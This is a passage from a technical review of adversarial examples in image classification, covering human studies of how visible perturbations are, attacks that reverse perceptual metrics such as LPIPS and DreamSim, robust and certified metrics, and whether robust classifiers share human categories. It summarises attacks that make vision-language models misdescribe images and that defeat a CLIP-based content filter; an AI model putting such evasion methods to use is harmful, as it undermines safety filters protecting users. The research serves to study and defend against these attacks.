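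Participants also didn't say what the images showed. *SCOOTER* sets three conditions for an unrestricted adversarial example: people must give the altered image the same label as the original, the model must give it a different one, and people's average rating of how real it looks must stay within the margin. The ratings test only the last condition. This matters most for ACA, whose images Fazlija and colleagues describe as entirely new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object in abstract form. Some may no longer fit the original label, so the classifier's new answer may not be a mistake.

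The participants were more alert than ordinary viewers. They knew some images were altered, had passed a test on spotting alterations, and could earn a place on a leaderboard by answering correctly. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to whether someone looking for changes would notice them.

Finally, the attacks targeted the most robust ResNet-50 on RobustBench at the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. An attack has to change an image more to fool such a model than to fool an ordinary one. Fazlija and colleagues note that the colour changes were stronger than in the original papers' examples, and suggest that the robust target may be one reason. Another may be that those papers show their best examples.

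To check whether the choice of target mattered, the researchers tested the same altered images on four ordinary classifiers. Changes that fooled more of these classifiers were not consistently easier or harder for people to see. But this doesn't show how visible the changes would have been if the attacks had targeted an ordinary classifier from the start. Finding out would require generating new images and having people rate them. The study shows that these attacks are visible when they target this robust model, but some might be less visible against a weaker one.

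### The same budget, different visibility

Human studies show that attacks with the same norm budget can differ in how visible their changes are. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four attacks that make vision-language models misdescribe images, all with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255. Each of ten participants saw 40 altered images, ten from each attack, and chose the 20 that looked most altered. The table shows how often they chose each attack's images and the average size of its changes. These sizes are on a per-pixel scale from 0 to 1, unlike the whole-image $\ell_2$ distances in earlier sections.

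| Attack | Chosen as altered | Size in $\ell_1$ | Size in $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 0.054 | 0.057 |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 0.059 | 0.060 |
| M-Attack | 30% | 0.030 | 0.036 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 0.038 | 0.044 |

The percentages compare how noticeable the attacks were, and are not detection rates. Participants were told that half of the images were altered, but all of them were. Because everyone had to choose exactly 20 out of 40, the four percentages must average 50%. M-Attack's 30% means its changes were less noticeable than those of the other attacks on average. If the other attacks had been subtler, participants would have had to choose more of M-Attack's unchanged images.

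The ranking still shows that the location and pattern of the changes matter, as well as their size. AnyAttack and SSA-CWA have the same $\ell_\infty$ budget, and SSA-CWA's changes are slightly larger in both of the other norms, yet participants chose AnyAttack's images far more often.

In a separate test of M-Attack-V2, participants saw 25 altered and 25 clean images in random order and labelled each one. At a budget of 16/255, they correctly labelled 42% of the altered images and 98% of the clean ones. At 8/255, they correctly labelled 27.4% and 93.1%.

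Zhao and colleagues emphasise that 58% of the altered images pass this check at the larger budget. But participants called only 2% of clean images altered, so they were clearly responding to something in the 42% they flagged. When they called an image altered, they were right about 95% of the time. Even at 8/255, they flagged altered images about four times as often as clean ones. Many individual changes went unnoticed, but overall, people didn't treat the attacked images like clean ones.

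Such a study could also use an equivalence test, comparing the share of images that participants called altered instead of the average rating. At the larger budget, the shares differ by 40 percentage points, so the attack would fail the test under any sensible margin.

### What a low score supports

The most careful wording comes from Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*. Their dataset contains 216,000 adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures. They report average LPIPS and SSIM scores for three $\ell_\infty$ budgets:

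| Budget | LPIPS (lower is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Eddoubi and colleagues write that a lower LPIPS value supports a claim of "lower measured distortion", but not a claim that people can't see the change. They therefore decline to call their own changes imperceptible, although in their abstract they refer to attackers using "imperceptible perturbations".

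Because of this distinction, a score cut-off alone can't prove that a change is invisible. Somebody would first have to show that people miss nearly all changes of that kind that meet the cut-off. A cut-off that works for blur may fail for recolouring. Hameed and György thought that changes to small photographs could be visible even at an SSIM of 0.95. By that standard, the 0.85 at RAID's smallest budget gives no assurance that people would miss the changes. Zhao and colleagues' participants missed most of M-Attack-V2's changes at the same pixel budget, but their result doesn't apply to RAID's images, which come from a different attack.

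Other papers use the word "imperceptibility" more loosely. Zhao and colleagues list the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ sizes of changes under the heading "Imperceptibility", even though their participants found SSA-CWA's larger changes less noticeable than AnyAttack's smaller ones.

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, use nine scores to test an addition to existing attacks that discourages extreme pixel changes. Six scores compare an image with its original (among them LPIPS and a version of TOPIQ), two rate the altered image alone, and one compares whole sets of images. Reporting all nine makes it harder to pick the one score that favours a new method. At a budget of 16/255, the addition improved all nine scores for six of seven attacks. For the seventh, it improved eight and worsened one.

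Attacks are often compared at a single perturbation budget, where a weak attack can look clean simply because it does little. At 16/255, images from PGD, a standard attack, had an LPIPS distance of 0.155 from the originals, compared with 0.293 for a newer attack called OPS. But PGD fooled the models only 32% of the time, against 96% for OPS. Dai and colleagues therefore varied the budget from 2/255 to 32/255 and compared attacks at equal success rates. OPS matched PGD's success with a much smaller budget, and at that budget it had better similarity scores.

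From this they conclude that stronger attacks are "in fact more stealthy than PGD". But no people rated the images, so the scores show only that stronger attacks cause less measured distortion for the same success rate.

Dai and colleagues' comparison is still a more reasonable use of automatic scores than ranking unrelated attacks, because they mostly compare two versions of the same attack on the same photographs. This resembles the forced-choice tests that researchers use to validate such metrics. If nearly all the scores improve for the same pictures, the changes have probably become less noticeable, but people may still be able to see them.

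Adding more scores doesn't necessarily add independent evidence. Five of the nine depend on features from neural networks, so they may make the same errors. In *SCOOTER*, a combination of eight scores still ranked the most obvious attack first.

The scores can also conflict. Among the seven original attacks, OPS scores best on NIQE, which estimates how natural an image looks without comparing it with the original. It scores worst on FID, which compares the altered images as a set with the real ones. Reporting both scores reveals the conflict, but only human judgments can show which is closer to what people see. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that none of their scores perfectly matches human perception, and they call human studies "the natural next step".

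## Do perceptual metrics hold up when someone optimises against them?

A researcher who uses LPIPS or TOPIQ to score a fixed set of altered images only needs the metric to be right about those images. Using a metric to limit an attack is harder, because the attack can try thousands of images and keep one that the metric misjudges. The metric's average agreement with people is therefore weak evidence that the limit works.

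If a metric badly misjudges one altered patch in a million, a random sample of 484,000 judgements, the size of BAPPS, would probably contain no such patch. But an attacker can search for one using the gradient of the metric's neural network, which shows how to adjust each pixel slightly to raise or lower the score. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) make the same point about models in general in *Lipschitz Thinking*, that harmful changes are easy to compute but rarely arise by chance.

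### Two errors and their effect on a robustness score

A metric can give a low score to a change that people notice, or a high score to one they don't. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) treats such mismatches as adversarial examples against the metric, and measures them by the gap between the intended and computed distances.

If a metric gives low scores to visible changes, the attacker can use images that the test should have excluded, which can make a model's robust accuracy look too low. Robust accuracy can look too high when the metric gives high scores to invisible changes, because the test then excludes images on which the model may fail.

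Here is an invented test with 100 photographs, which is meant to allow only invisible changes:

| Photographs | Can an invisible change fool the model? | The metric's error | Counted as robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | no | none | yes |
| 30 | no | low score for a visible change that fools the model | no |
| 25 | yes | high score for every invisible change that fools the model | yes |
| 15 | yes | none | no |

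The test reports a robust accuracy of 55%, close to the true 60%, but only because its errors mostly cancel out. It is wrong about 55 of the 100 photographs. If the metric's only error were giving low scores to visible changes, the test would have reported 30%. If its only error were giving high scores to invisible changes, the test would have reported 85%. A metric that makes just one kind of error gives a lower or an upper bound on the true accuracy, but a metric that makes both kinds gives no bound.

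### Reversing a metric's choice

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested whether small changes could reverse a metric's forced choices. They took 12,227 examples from BAPPS in which all the human raters agreed on which of two distorted patches was closer to the reference. They then altered the closer patch slightly until the metric scored it as farther away than the other.

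The main attack changed each pixel value by at most 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, or just under 4 brightness levels out of 255. Another attack changed a single pixel by any amount. The table gives the share of initially correct choices that each attack reversed. The last column gives the share of all 12,227 choices that were still correct after the main attack.

| Metric | Correct before attack | Reversed by small changes | Reversed by one pixel | Correct after small changes |
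|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ distance | 80% | 24% | 43% | 61% |
| SSIM | 81% | 54% | 18% | 38% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 83% | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 90% | 88% | 66% | 11% |
| DISTS | 91% | 21% | 67% | 72% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92% | 78% | 82% | 20% |

LPIPS with AlexNet is the best of these metrics on unaltered patches, but after the attack, plain pixel distance makes three times as many correct choices as LPIPS does. DISTS also uses a neural network, but it compares overall statistics of the network's features instead of matching them location by location, and it does much better than LPIPS after the attack. So using a neural network doesn't necessarily make a metric this fragile.

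If a metric's two distances were nearly equal to begin with, a slight change is enough to reverse them, so a reversal doesn't always mean that the metric made a large mistake. This explains why even $\ell_2$ distance loses a quarter of its correct choices, and helps explain why the results vary so much between datasets. With larger photographs from a compression contest, the main attack reversed 99.7% of LPIPS's correct choices and 80% of those of $\ell_2$ distance. On a set chosen because people strongly preferred one image, it still reversed 73% for LPIPS but only 6% for $\ell_2$ distance.

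Ghildyal and Liu relied on the pixel error and their own inspection of the images to judge that the changes were invisible, and did not run a study to check. Some of the single-pixel changes may show up as a dot. That matters less here than usual, because a faint dot is unlikely to change anyone's mind about which patch is closer when everyone had agreed on the answer.

When an attacker reverses a metric's choice by altering the closer patch, the metric assigns a large distance to a change that people barely notice. Ghildyal and Liu also altered the patch that people considered farther from the reference until LPIPS scored it as closer. This worked for 59.9% of the choices that LPIPS had got right, so an attacker can make LPIPS either overstate or understate a difference.

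Attacks on one metric also transfer to others to some extent. Ghildyal and Liu made 2,726 altered patches by slightly bending images to fool LPIPS, then tested them on 18 other metrics or versions of metrics. Depending on the metric, the patches reversed 2% to 31% of the choices it had originally got right. The highest figure was for PIM, which had earlier proved robust to small shifts. Adding 20 steps of small pixel changes, again aimed only at LPIPS, raised the range to 10% to 43%.

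Dai and colleagues say the risk of such attacks is one reason to report several scores. The transfer results partly support this, because most of the attacked patches didn't fool most of the other metrics. But these attacks targeted only LPIPS, and an attacker who knows which scores a researcher will report can optimise against all of them at once.

### Training the metric on attacked images

An obvious repair is to train the metric in the same way as a robust classifier. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, apply adversarial training to the human choices that LPIPS learned from. If people compared patches $x_0$ and $x_1$ with a reference $x$, and $h$ records their answer, training solves

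$$\min_{\theta,w}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ L\big(g_\theta(d_w(x,x_0+\delta),\,d_w(x,x_1)),\,h\big).$$

Here $d_w$ is the LPIPS distance with weights $w$, and $g_\theta$ is the small network that predicts people's choice from the two distances. The attack alters $x_0$ to make the prediction as bad as possible, and training adjusts the metric to predict $h$ anyway. The formula assumes people would give the same answer after the change.

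The researchers searched for changes of up to 0.05 per pixel value that made the LPIPS distance as large as possible. Nearly all the altered photographs ended up more than 0.5 from their originals, the bound Laidlaw and colleagues used for their perceptual threat model. In seven examples, LPIPS gave distances between 1.20 and 1.69, while R-LPIPS gave between 0.03 and 0.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.05 is about 13 brightness levels, so people might notice some of these changes, but a distance above 1.2 is still far too large for them.

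The improvement in agreement with people was much smaller. Averaged over the six types of distortion in BAPPS, R-LPIPS scored 69.2% on unaltered patches, compared with 69.8% for LPIPS. When an attack changed one of the two distorted patches by up to 8/255, R-LPIPS scored 62.4% and LPIPS 59.9%.

Ghazanfari and colleagues also used R-LPIPS to limit how much attacks on Laidlaw and colleagues' classifiers could change an image. The most robust classifier's accuracy under attack was 9.8% with an LPIPS bound of 0.5, but only 0.2% with an R-LPIPS bound of 0.5. They present this as a stronger attack. But R-LPIPS gave their seven examples distances about 30 times smaller than LPIPS did, so the same bound allows much larger changes. Each new metric therefore needs its own bound, and setting it requires human judgments.

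### A distance with a provable limit

Adversarial training gives no guarantee against attacks that the training didn't include. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, built a metric with a provable guarantee. They started from DreamSim, which they showed to be very fragile. DreamSim agreed with people 96% of the time on NIGHTS, the collection of human choices it was tuned on. An adversarial change to the reference image with an $\ell_2$ size of 0.5 reduced agreement to 46%, and a change of size 2 reduced it to below 1%.

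In another test, changes with an $\ell_2$ size of 1 moved photographs to an average DreamSim distance of about 0.6 from their originals, which is as far apart as some pairs of photographs of entirely different things. A change of this size alters each colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph by less than one brightness level if it is spread evenly.

LipSim uses a 1-Lipschitz network, which cannot increase the distance between two inputs. Brau and colleagues explain that a chain of layers is 1-Lipschitz if each layer is. DreamSim's networks can't be used because they contain attention layers, which have no fixed limit on how much they can amplify a change. Ghazanfari and colleagues therefore trained a 1-Lipschitz network to imitate DreamSim's features, then tuned it on the human choices in NIGHTS.

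Write $f(x)$ for the network's features, rescaled to length 1, and define the distance as $d(x_1,x_2)=1-\langle f(x_1),f(x_2)\rangle$. If an attacker adds a change $\delta$ to $x_1$, then

$$|d(x_1+\delta,x_2)-d(x_1,x_2)|=|\langle f(x_1+\delta)-f(x_1),\,f(x_2)\rangle|\le\|f(x_1+\delta)-f(x_1)\|_2\le\|\delta\|_2.$$

The first inequality holds because $f(x_2)$ has length 1, and the second because the network is 1-Lipschitz. So the distance cannot change by more than the $\ell_2$ norm of the perturbation.

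The same reasoning gives a certificate for forced choices. If the metric puts $x_1$ closer to the reference $x$ than $x_0$, no change to the reference can reverse the choice as long as it is smaller than

$$\frac{d(x,x_0)-d(x,x_1)}{\|f(x_0)-f(x_1)\|_2}.$$

For example, with distances of 0.30 and 0.22 and features that are 0.4 apart, the choice is safe against any change smaller than 0.2.

In practice, these guarantees are small. One version of LipSim agreed with people on 82.9% of unaltered NIGHTS examples. Its certified agreement was 66.4% for $\ell_2$ changes of up to 36/255 and 23.5% for changes of up to 108/255. Changing 11,664 of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 photograph by one level each gives an $\ell_2$ change of 108/255. Earlier methods with proofs had looser bounds and were much slower, because they had to test many random samples for every image.

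The proven inequality limits how far a small extra change can push a score up or down, but it doesn't ensure that the original score was right. For example, a metric that gave every pair of images a distance of 0 would satisfy the inequality but be useless.

### Metrics built from robust CLIP models

The strongest results so far come from large general-purpose networks that were made robust before being used as metrics. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues start from CLIP, a network trained to match photographs with their captions, and compare two images by the angle between their CLIP features.

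They made CLIP robust on ImageNet photographs, against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 4/255, in two ways. TeCoA trains the network to keep naming the right ImageNet class. FARE needs no labels. It minimises

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\|_2^2,$$

so the new network's features for the altered image stay close to the original network's features for the unaltered one.

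The table shows how often each metric agreed with people, in per cent. The attacks changed the reference image by up to 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ or 3 in $\ell_2$.

| Metric | NIGHTS, unaltered | NIGHTS, $\ell_\infty$ | NIGHTS, $\ell_2$ | BAPPS, unaltered | BAPPS, $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 | 72.8 | 7.0 |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1 | 32.8 | 53.1 | 73.1 | 7.0 |
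| CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP with FARE | 90.6 | 74.3 | 66.1 | 74.0 | 19.0 |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.5 | 74.1 | 26.8 |
| CLIP with TeCoA, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0 | 87.2 | 84.5 | 74.7 | 29.2 |

Like most robust classifiers, these CLIP models lose some accuracy at naming objects, but their similarity scores match people's judgements more closely than before. Croce and colleagues suggest that the robust training suppresses faint patterns that people don't use. The FARE version also shows that this training can make a metric much more robust without using class labels.

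R-LPIPS does far worse here than in its own paper, where it still scored 62% under a larger change. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Croce and colleagues attack the reference image, which affects both distances, and score the choices differently. (They also list identical attacked scores on BAPPS for R-LPIPS and the most robust version of LipSim, under both norms, so one pair may be a copying error.) Still, the drop to 16% on NIGHTS suggests the original tests were too weak.

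The BAPPS results matter most for robustness testing because BAPPS compares a patch with blurred, noisy or warped copies. This is closer to what a metric has to judge in an attack than NIGHTS, where the images differ in things like pose or the number of objects. Under attack, even the best robust metric agrees with people only about 30% of the time on BAPPS. Part of the reason may be that many BAPPS choices are close calls that people often disagree about.

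All of these attacks search for small changes that disturb a score. Croce and colleagues also ran an experiment relevant to the opposite error, where a metric gives a low distance to images that look nothing alike. They started from a noisy grey image and adjusted it until its features matched those of a photograph. With ordinary CLIP, the result still looked like noise, so the metric rated noise and a photograph as very similar. With the robust versions, the result showed recognisable subjects and colours, and even some of the text in the photograph. Sometimes the whole scene was mirrored, which a viewer would notice at once. A low distance from this metric is therefore better evidence that two images have the same content than that they are indistinguishable.

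### Is the repair circular?

R-LPIPS and the robust CLIP models are trained on image changes bounded by a pixel norm, and LipSim's guarantee is stated in $\ell_2$ distance, so all of them define robustness using the pixel distance that perceptual metrics were supposed to replace. Even the "unseen" attack in Croce and colleagues' tests only replaces one pixel norm with another.

A small ball is arguably enough to start from, because training the metric only requires that people's answers stay the same inside it. Goodfellow uses this argument to justify copying labels to nearby images. The assumption is safer here than in most robustness tests, because the allowed perturbation is small and people are choosing between two visibly different images, so faint noise will rarely change their choice.

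The ball can also be centred on an image other than the original photograph. Suppose LipSim correctly gives a distance of 0.05 between a photograph and a copy shifted by one pixel. Every image within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.1 of the shifted copy is then at most 0.15 from the photograph according to LipSim, even though the copy may be very far from the photograph in $\ell_2$ distance. Together, small balls around many such copies cover images that no single norm ball of reasonable size could.

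I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, but it depends on the metric being right about the shifted copy.

The only support for that claim is the metric's average agreement with people, but an attacker can search for a shift, warp or colour change that the metric misjudges. Attacks that warp or recolour images would test the claim better than attacks bounded by another pixel norm.

The assumption about people's answers isn't exactly true either. Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026), in *BiRQA*, point out that an attack doesn't change an image's class but does slightly lower the quality people see. Earlier researchers used another metric to correct the human ratings for this, but that metric may also be vulnerable to attack. Gushchin and colleagues avoid the correction by leaving some images in each training batch unaltered as anchors. Training then requires only that an attacked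 image stay ranked between the anchors that people rated just below and just above it.

They prove that the error in the predicted rating is then at most

$$\varepsilon+\eta+R\delta,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error on the anchors, $\eta$ is the largest gap in human rating between an image and its nearest anchors, $R$ is the range of ratings, and $\delta$ is the largest ranking violation as a fraction of that range. With values of 0.1, 0.25, 10 and 0.01, the error is at most 0.45 points out of 10. This isn't a certificate like LipSim's, because it applies only to attacked images whose ranking violation has been measured. A stronger attack could find an image with a larger one.

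The tests used KADID-10k, which has 10,125 distorted versions of 81 photographs. Under the strongest attack at 8/255, LPIPS's rank correlation with people's ratings fell from 0.89 to 0.24. Training LPIPS with anchors raised its correlation under attack to 0.53, compared with 0.27 for R-LPIPS. BiRQA, the new metric from 2026, did best both with and without an attack, but its correlation still fell by more than a third, from 0.94 to 0.60.

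### Robust metrics outside robustness testing

Metrics can fail under optimisation even when nobody intends an attack. Gushchin and colleagues cite research in which image-restoration programs trained to improve a fragile metric's score produced worse pictures or added visible artefacts. They also warn that people could manipulate image search rankings and public benchmarks that rely on such scores.

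Content filters face deliberate attacks. Croce and colleagues built a simple pornography filter that gives each image the label of its most similar labelled example, the same rule as in the proof of Lemma 4. With ordinary CLIP features, it recognised 91.6% of unsafe images, but only 4.2% after changes of up to 8/255. With the FARE version, the figures were 92.2% and 75.0%.

*Double Down on Defense* (2026) adds a provable guarantee to perceptual hashes, short codes that let a website recognise copies of a known image. Its method works with an existing hash and calculates an $\ell_2$ radius within which no change can stop a copy from matching. A pixel-norm guarantee suits this task because the aim is to match near-identical copies. The guarantee covers attempts to evade a match, but not mistaken matches between unrelated images.

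In Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, the metric has a more unusual job. A counterfactual explanation is an altered image that shows what would have to be different for a model to give another answer. The usual way to find one is to minimise

$$r(x^*,x)+\lambda\,\ell(f(x),y'),$$

where $x^*$ is the original image, $r$ is a distance, and the second term rewards the new answer $y'$. A search for an adversarial example can use the same formula. Zaher and colleagues argue that the choice of $r$ largely decides which of the two comes out. A fragile distance allows faint patterns that fool the model, while a robust one favours changes that a person can understand.

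Their method uses an image generator to build a series of pictures from the original to an example of the new class. It then adjusts the series so that a robust network's features change as little as possible from one picture to the next, which approximates a shortest path, or geodesic. Finally, it moves the end of the path back towards the original while the model still predicts the new class. In experiments on three image datasets, the method worked better than earlier ones, including some that measured distance with pixels or an ordinary classifier's features.

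## Do robust classifiers draw categories where people do?

An aligned distance and a perfect classifier can each be derived from the other, so progress on one could help with the other. Researchers could train a robust classifier, measure distance with its features (as the robust CLIP metrics do), and use that distance to choose the allowed changes for the next round of training. This would work if robust training made a model's categories more like people's. But if it only made the model's answers more stable, the model's mistakes about what images show would carry over to the metric, and a test based on that metric might not reveal them.

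### Small changes that alter people's answers

The best-known evidence that robust models share people's categories comes from Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023). They used each of four neural networks to search for changes to a photograph that would alter that network's label, then showed the altered photographs to 119 people. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, and people chose one of nine animal categories. One network had ordinary training, and the other three had adversarial training with $\ell_2$ budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

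The researchers concentrated on changes with an $\ell_2$ size of up to 30. A change of size 30, spread evenly, would shift each colour value by about 20 brightness levels. The median distance between two of their photographs is about 132, according to the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. Random noise of size 30 hardly affects people, who made errors on 13.4% of noisy images and 11.6% of clean ones.

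Changes designed with the ordinary network had little effect on people either. But changes of size 30 designed with the network trained at a budget of 3 made people abandon the original category about 90% of the time. When the changes targeted a particular new category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Blending in part of a photograph of the target animal, at the same size of change, had almost no effect. The disruption was about as strong when people saw the images for 800 milliseconds, so the brief viewing time didn't cause it.

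These images are large-budget examples of the invariance trade-off, which Bartoldson and colleagues found in a milder form on CIFAR-10.

However, robust networks did not fully match people. People typically needed a change about twice as large to be misled as often as a second network of the same kind. So as a photograph of a dog gradually changes into a cat, the network will tend to switch its answer well before people do.

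Robust networks can also make images easier to recognise. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) showed people animal photographs for 17 milliseconds and asked them to choose among 16 categories. People were right 75% of the time on the originals and up to 84% after a robust network altered the photographs to raise its own score for the correct category. Three standard image-enhancement tools made larger changes but didn't help. The network's score on an unaltered image also predicted, to some extent, whether people would get it right.

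Recordings from monkeys support this. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared an ordinary and a robust network that predicted neurons' responses to natural photographs about equally well. They then used each network to design series of images meant to raise or lower those responses step by step. In the first monkey, the average correlation between intended and actual responses was 0.855 for the robust network and 0.470 for the ordinary one. The match is only partial here too. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) found that a leading network model predicted larger effects on monkeys' neurons than they measured.

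### Images that a model treats as equivalent

These experiments test whether people respond to the changes that a robust network responds to. A network may also ignore differences that matter to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) devised a test for this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded the network's internal activations for a photograph at one stage, then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced nearly the same activations. The resulting image, called a model metamer, is one that the network treats as equivalent to the photograph from that stage on, whatever it looks like to a person.

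Croce and colleagues tested their CLIP metrics in much the same way, using the noisy grey image. So when people can't recognise a metamer, any metric that compares activations at that stage has also failed.

For ordinary networks, metamers from late stages mostly looked like noise. People sorted them into 16 categories at close to chance, while the networks recognised them as easily as the photographs. Adversarial training made the metamers clearly easier for people to recognise in every version Feather and colleagues tried, but training with random changes of the same size didn't. Even after adversarial training, people found late-stage metamers harder to recognise than photographs.

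More robust networks didn't reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and metamer recognisability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. In another comparison, two networks were about equally robust, but one's metamers were much easier to recognise than the other's.

Feather and colleagues explain this by comparing sets of images. For a photograph $x$, let $I_{\text{people}}$ be the images that people can't tell from $x$, and $C_{\text{people}}$ the images that they put in the same category as $x$. Let $I_{\text{model}}$ be the model's metamers for $x$, and $C_{\text{model}}$ the images to which the model gives the same label. Then

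$$\text{robustness to invisible changes:}\quad I_{\text{people}}\subseteq C_{\text{model}},$$

$$\text{recognisable metamers:}\quad I_{\text{model}}\subseteq C_{\text{people}}.$$

Neither condition implies the other. A model that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust on photographs of cats, but noise can be a metamer for any of them. A model that copies its input has recognisable metamers, because each photograph's only metamer is itself, but it can't classify anything.

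The metamers that people couldn't recognise were usually unrecognisable to other networks too. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be peculiar to that network. Combining several networks might remove some of these peculiarities. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that metamers shared by several robust convolutional networks can look natural and be recognisable. Metamers shared by several robust transformers (a different network design) also looked natural but scored low on recognisability.

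### Making two models disagree

Ordinary test photographs are a poor test of whether a model shares people's categories, because accurate models and people agree about most of them. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) imagine a network that separates pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, since owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wildlife with better equipment. The network could score well on a test set without using any of the features people use.

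They therefore searched for images on which two models confidently disagree, which they call controversial stimuli. For models whose label probabilities add up to 1, the score of an image $x$ can be written

$$c(x)=\min\{\,p_A(y_a\mid x),\ p_B(y_b\mid x)\,\},$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities from models A and B, and $y_a$ and $y_b$ are two different labels. If model A gives "7" a probability of 0.9 and model B gives "3" a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.8. If both models favour "7", the score is close to zero.

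The search doesn't need a distance between images or an assumption about which changes keep the true label. At least one of the two models must be wrong, whatever the image shows. People only have to label the finished image, so the method avoids the problem that led researchers to use norm balls and perceptual metrics.

Golan and colleagues tested nine MNIST models with 820 images and 30 people. ABS, the defence with a learned model of each digit, predicted people's answers best, even though it had done badly under $\ell_\infty$ attack in Tramèr and colleagues' comparison. A network adversarially trained on $\ell_2$ changes also did fairly well, but one trained on $\ell_\infty$ changes did significantly worse than ABS. On CIFAR-10, two adversarially trained networks predicted people's answers better than the ordinary ones did, and only a network that also learned which images are likely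 to occur did better still. No model in either experiment predicted a person's answers as well as other people's answers did.

### Robust ImageNet models against 60 people

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers. Two were convolutional networks and two were transformers, and all were adversarially trained at the standard $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255.

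When earlier researchers set robust models against each other, the search often produced images that people couldn't recognise. A classifier has to give some label even to a meaningless pattern, so such images are weak evidence about its category borders. Reznik and colleagues therefore searched only among pictures that an image generator, BigGAN, could produce. The search adjusted 130 numbers that control the generator, to minimise

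$$-\log p_A(y_a\mid x)-\log p_B(y_b\mid x).$$

This is close to zero only when both models are nearly certain of their different answers. The eight categories, which included lion, race car and container ship, gave 56 ordered pairs of labels. With three images for each pair of labels and each of the six pairs of models, there were 1,008 images. Sixty people judged 168 images each, choosing between the two labels that the models favoured and stating how confident they were. Ten people judged each image.

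The table shows how well different predictors matched a person's answers. An image "targets" a model if the search used that model.

| Predictor | Images | Match with a person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four models | those targeting that model | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people | the same images | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four models | those targeting two other models | 64.6–72.0% |
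| 17 further robust models | all | 60.7–73.2%, average 67.3% |
| One other person | all | 81.3% |

When all ten people gave the same answer, the targeted models matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the models matched 48.0% to 52.6% of their answers, so guessing doesn't explain the low scores in the first row. On a measure that accounts for confidence, the two convolutional networks corresponded weakly with people, and the transformers showed no statistically significant correspondence.

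### Did the design force the result?

Reznik and colleagues checked whether a targeted model could have scored well by simulating people who followed one model's preferences when choosing categories and disagreed with each other about as much as the real participants did. That model matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the simulated answers on the images targeting it. So the experiment could have shown it if one of the four models had shared people's categories.

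However, the design fixed the average of the four scores at about 50%, whatever people answered. The two targeted models always favoured opposite labels, and people had to choose one of those two labels, so each answer matched exactly one model. Each model was also a target in the same number of images. If one model had scored 87%, the other three would have averaged about 38%. If all four models had been equally close to people, each would have scored about 50%, however close they were, as long as the search could still find images on which they disagreed.

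The near-chance scores therefore show that none of the four models is much closer to people than the others, but they don't measure how often the models are wrong in general. The search found confident disagreements for every pair of models and every pair of labels, and people mostly agreed with one another about the images. This counts against the models because, on each image, at least one leading robust model goes against most people's judgement, except in the few cases where people are evenly split.

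The results for the 17 further models are better evidence of a general gap, because the design doesn't determine their average result. These models matched a person 14 percentage points less often than another person did. They also matched one another only 67.2% of the time, so they don't seem to share a different set of categories. But the images were chosen because robust models disagree about them, with no similar search for images that people disagree about, so the gap on ordinary photographs could be much smaller.

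Reznik and colleagues also tested whether the 17 models' agreement with people correlated with their size, ordinary accuracy or robust accuracy. The correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was statistically significant, so there is no sign that models with higher robust accuracy agree more with people. With so few models, however, a correlation would have to be almost 0.5 to be significant, so a weak link is still possible.

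### Why both sets of results can be true

Robust training constrains a model's answers only near the training photographs. In $\ell_2$ distance, two photographs are typically more than 20 times as far apart as the 4/255 ball reaches. So most of the space between a photograph of a dog and one of a cat lies outside both balls, and the training objective doesn't specify where in that space the border between the two categories should be. Reznik and colleagues searched without staying near any photograph and found images there that people classify consistently and robust models don't.

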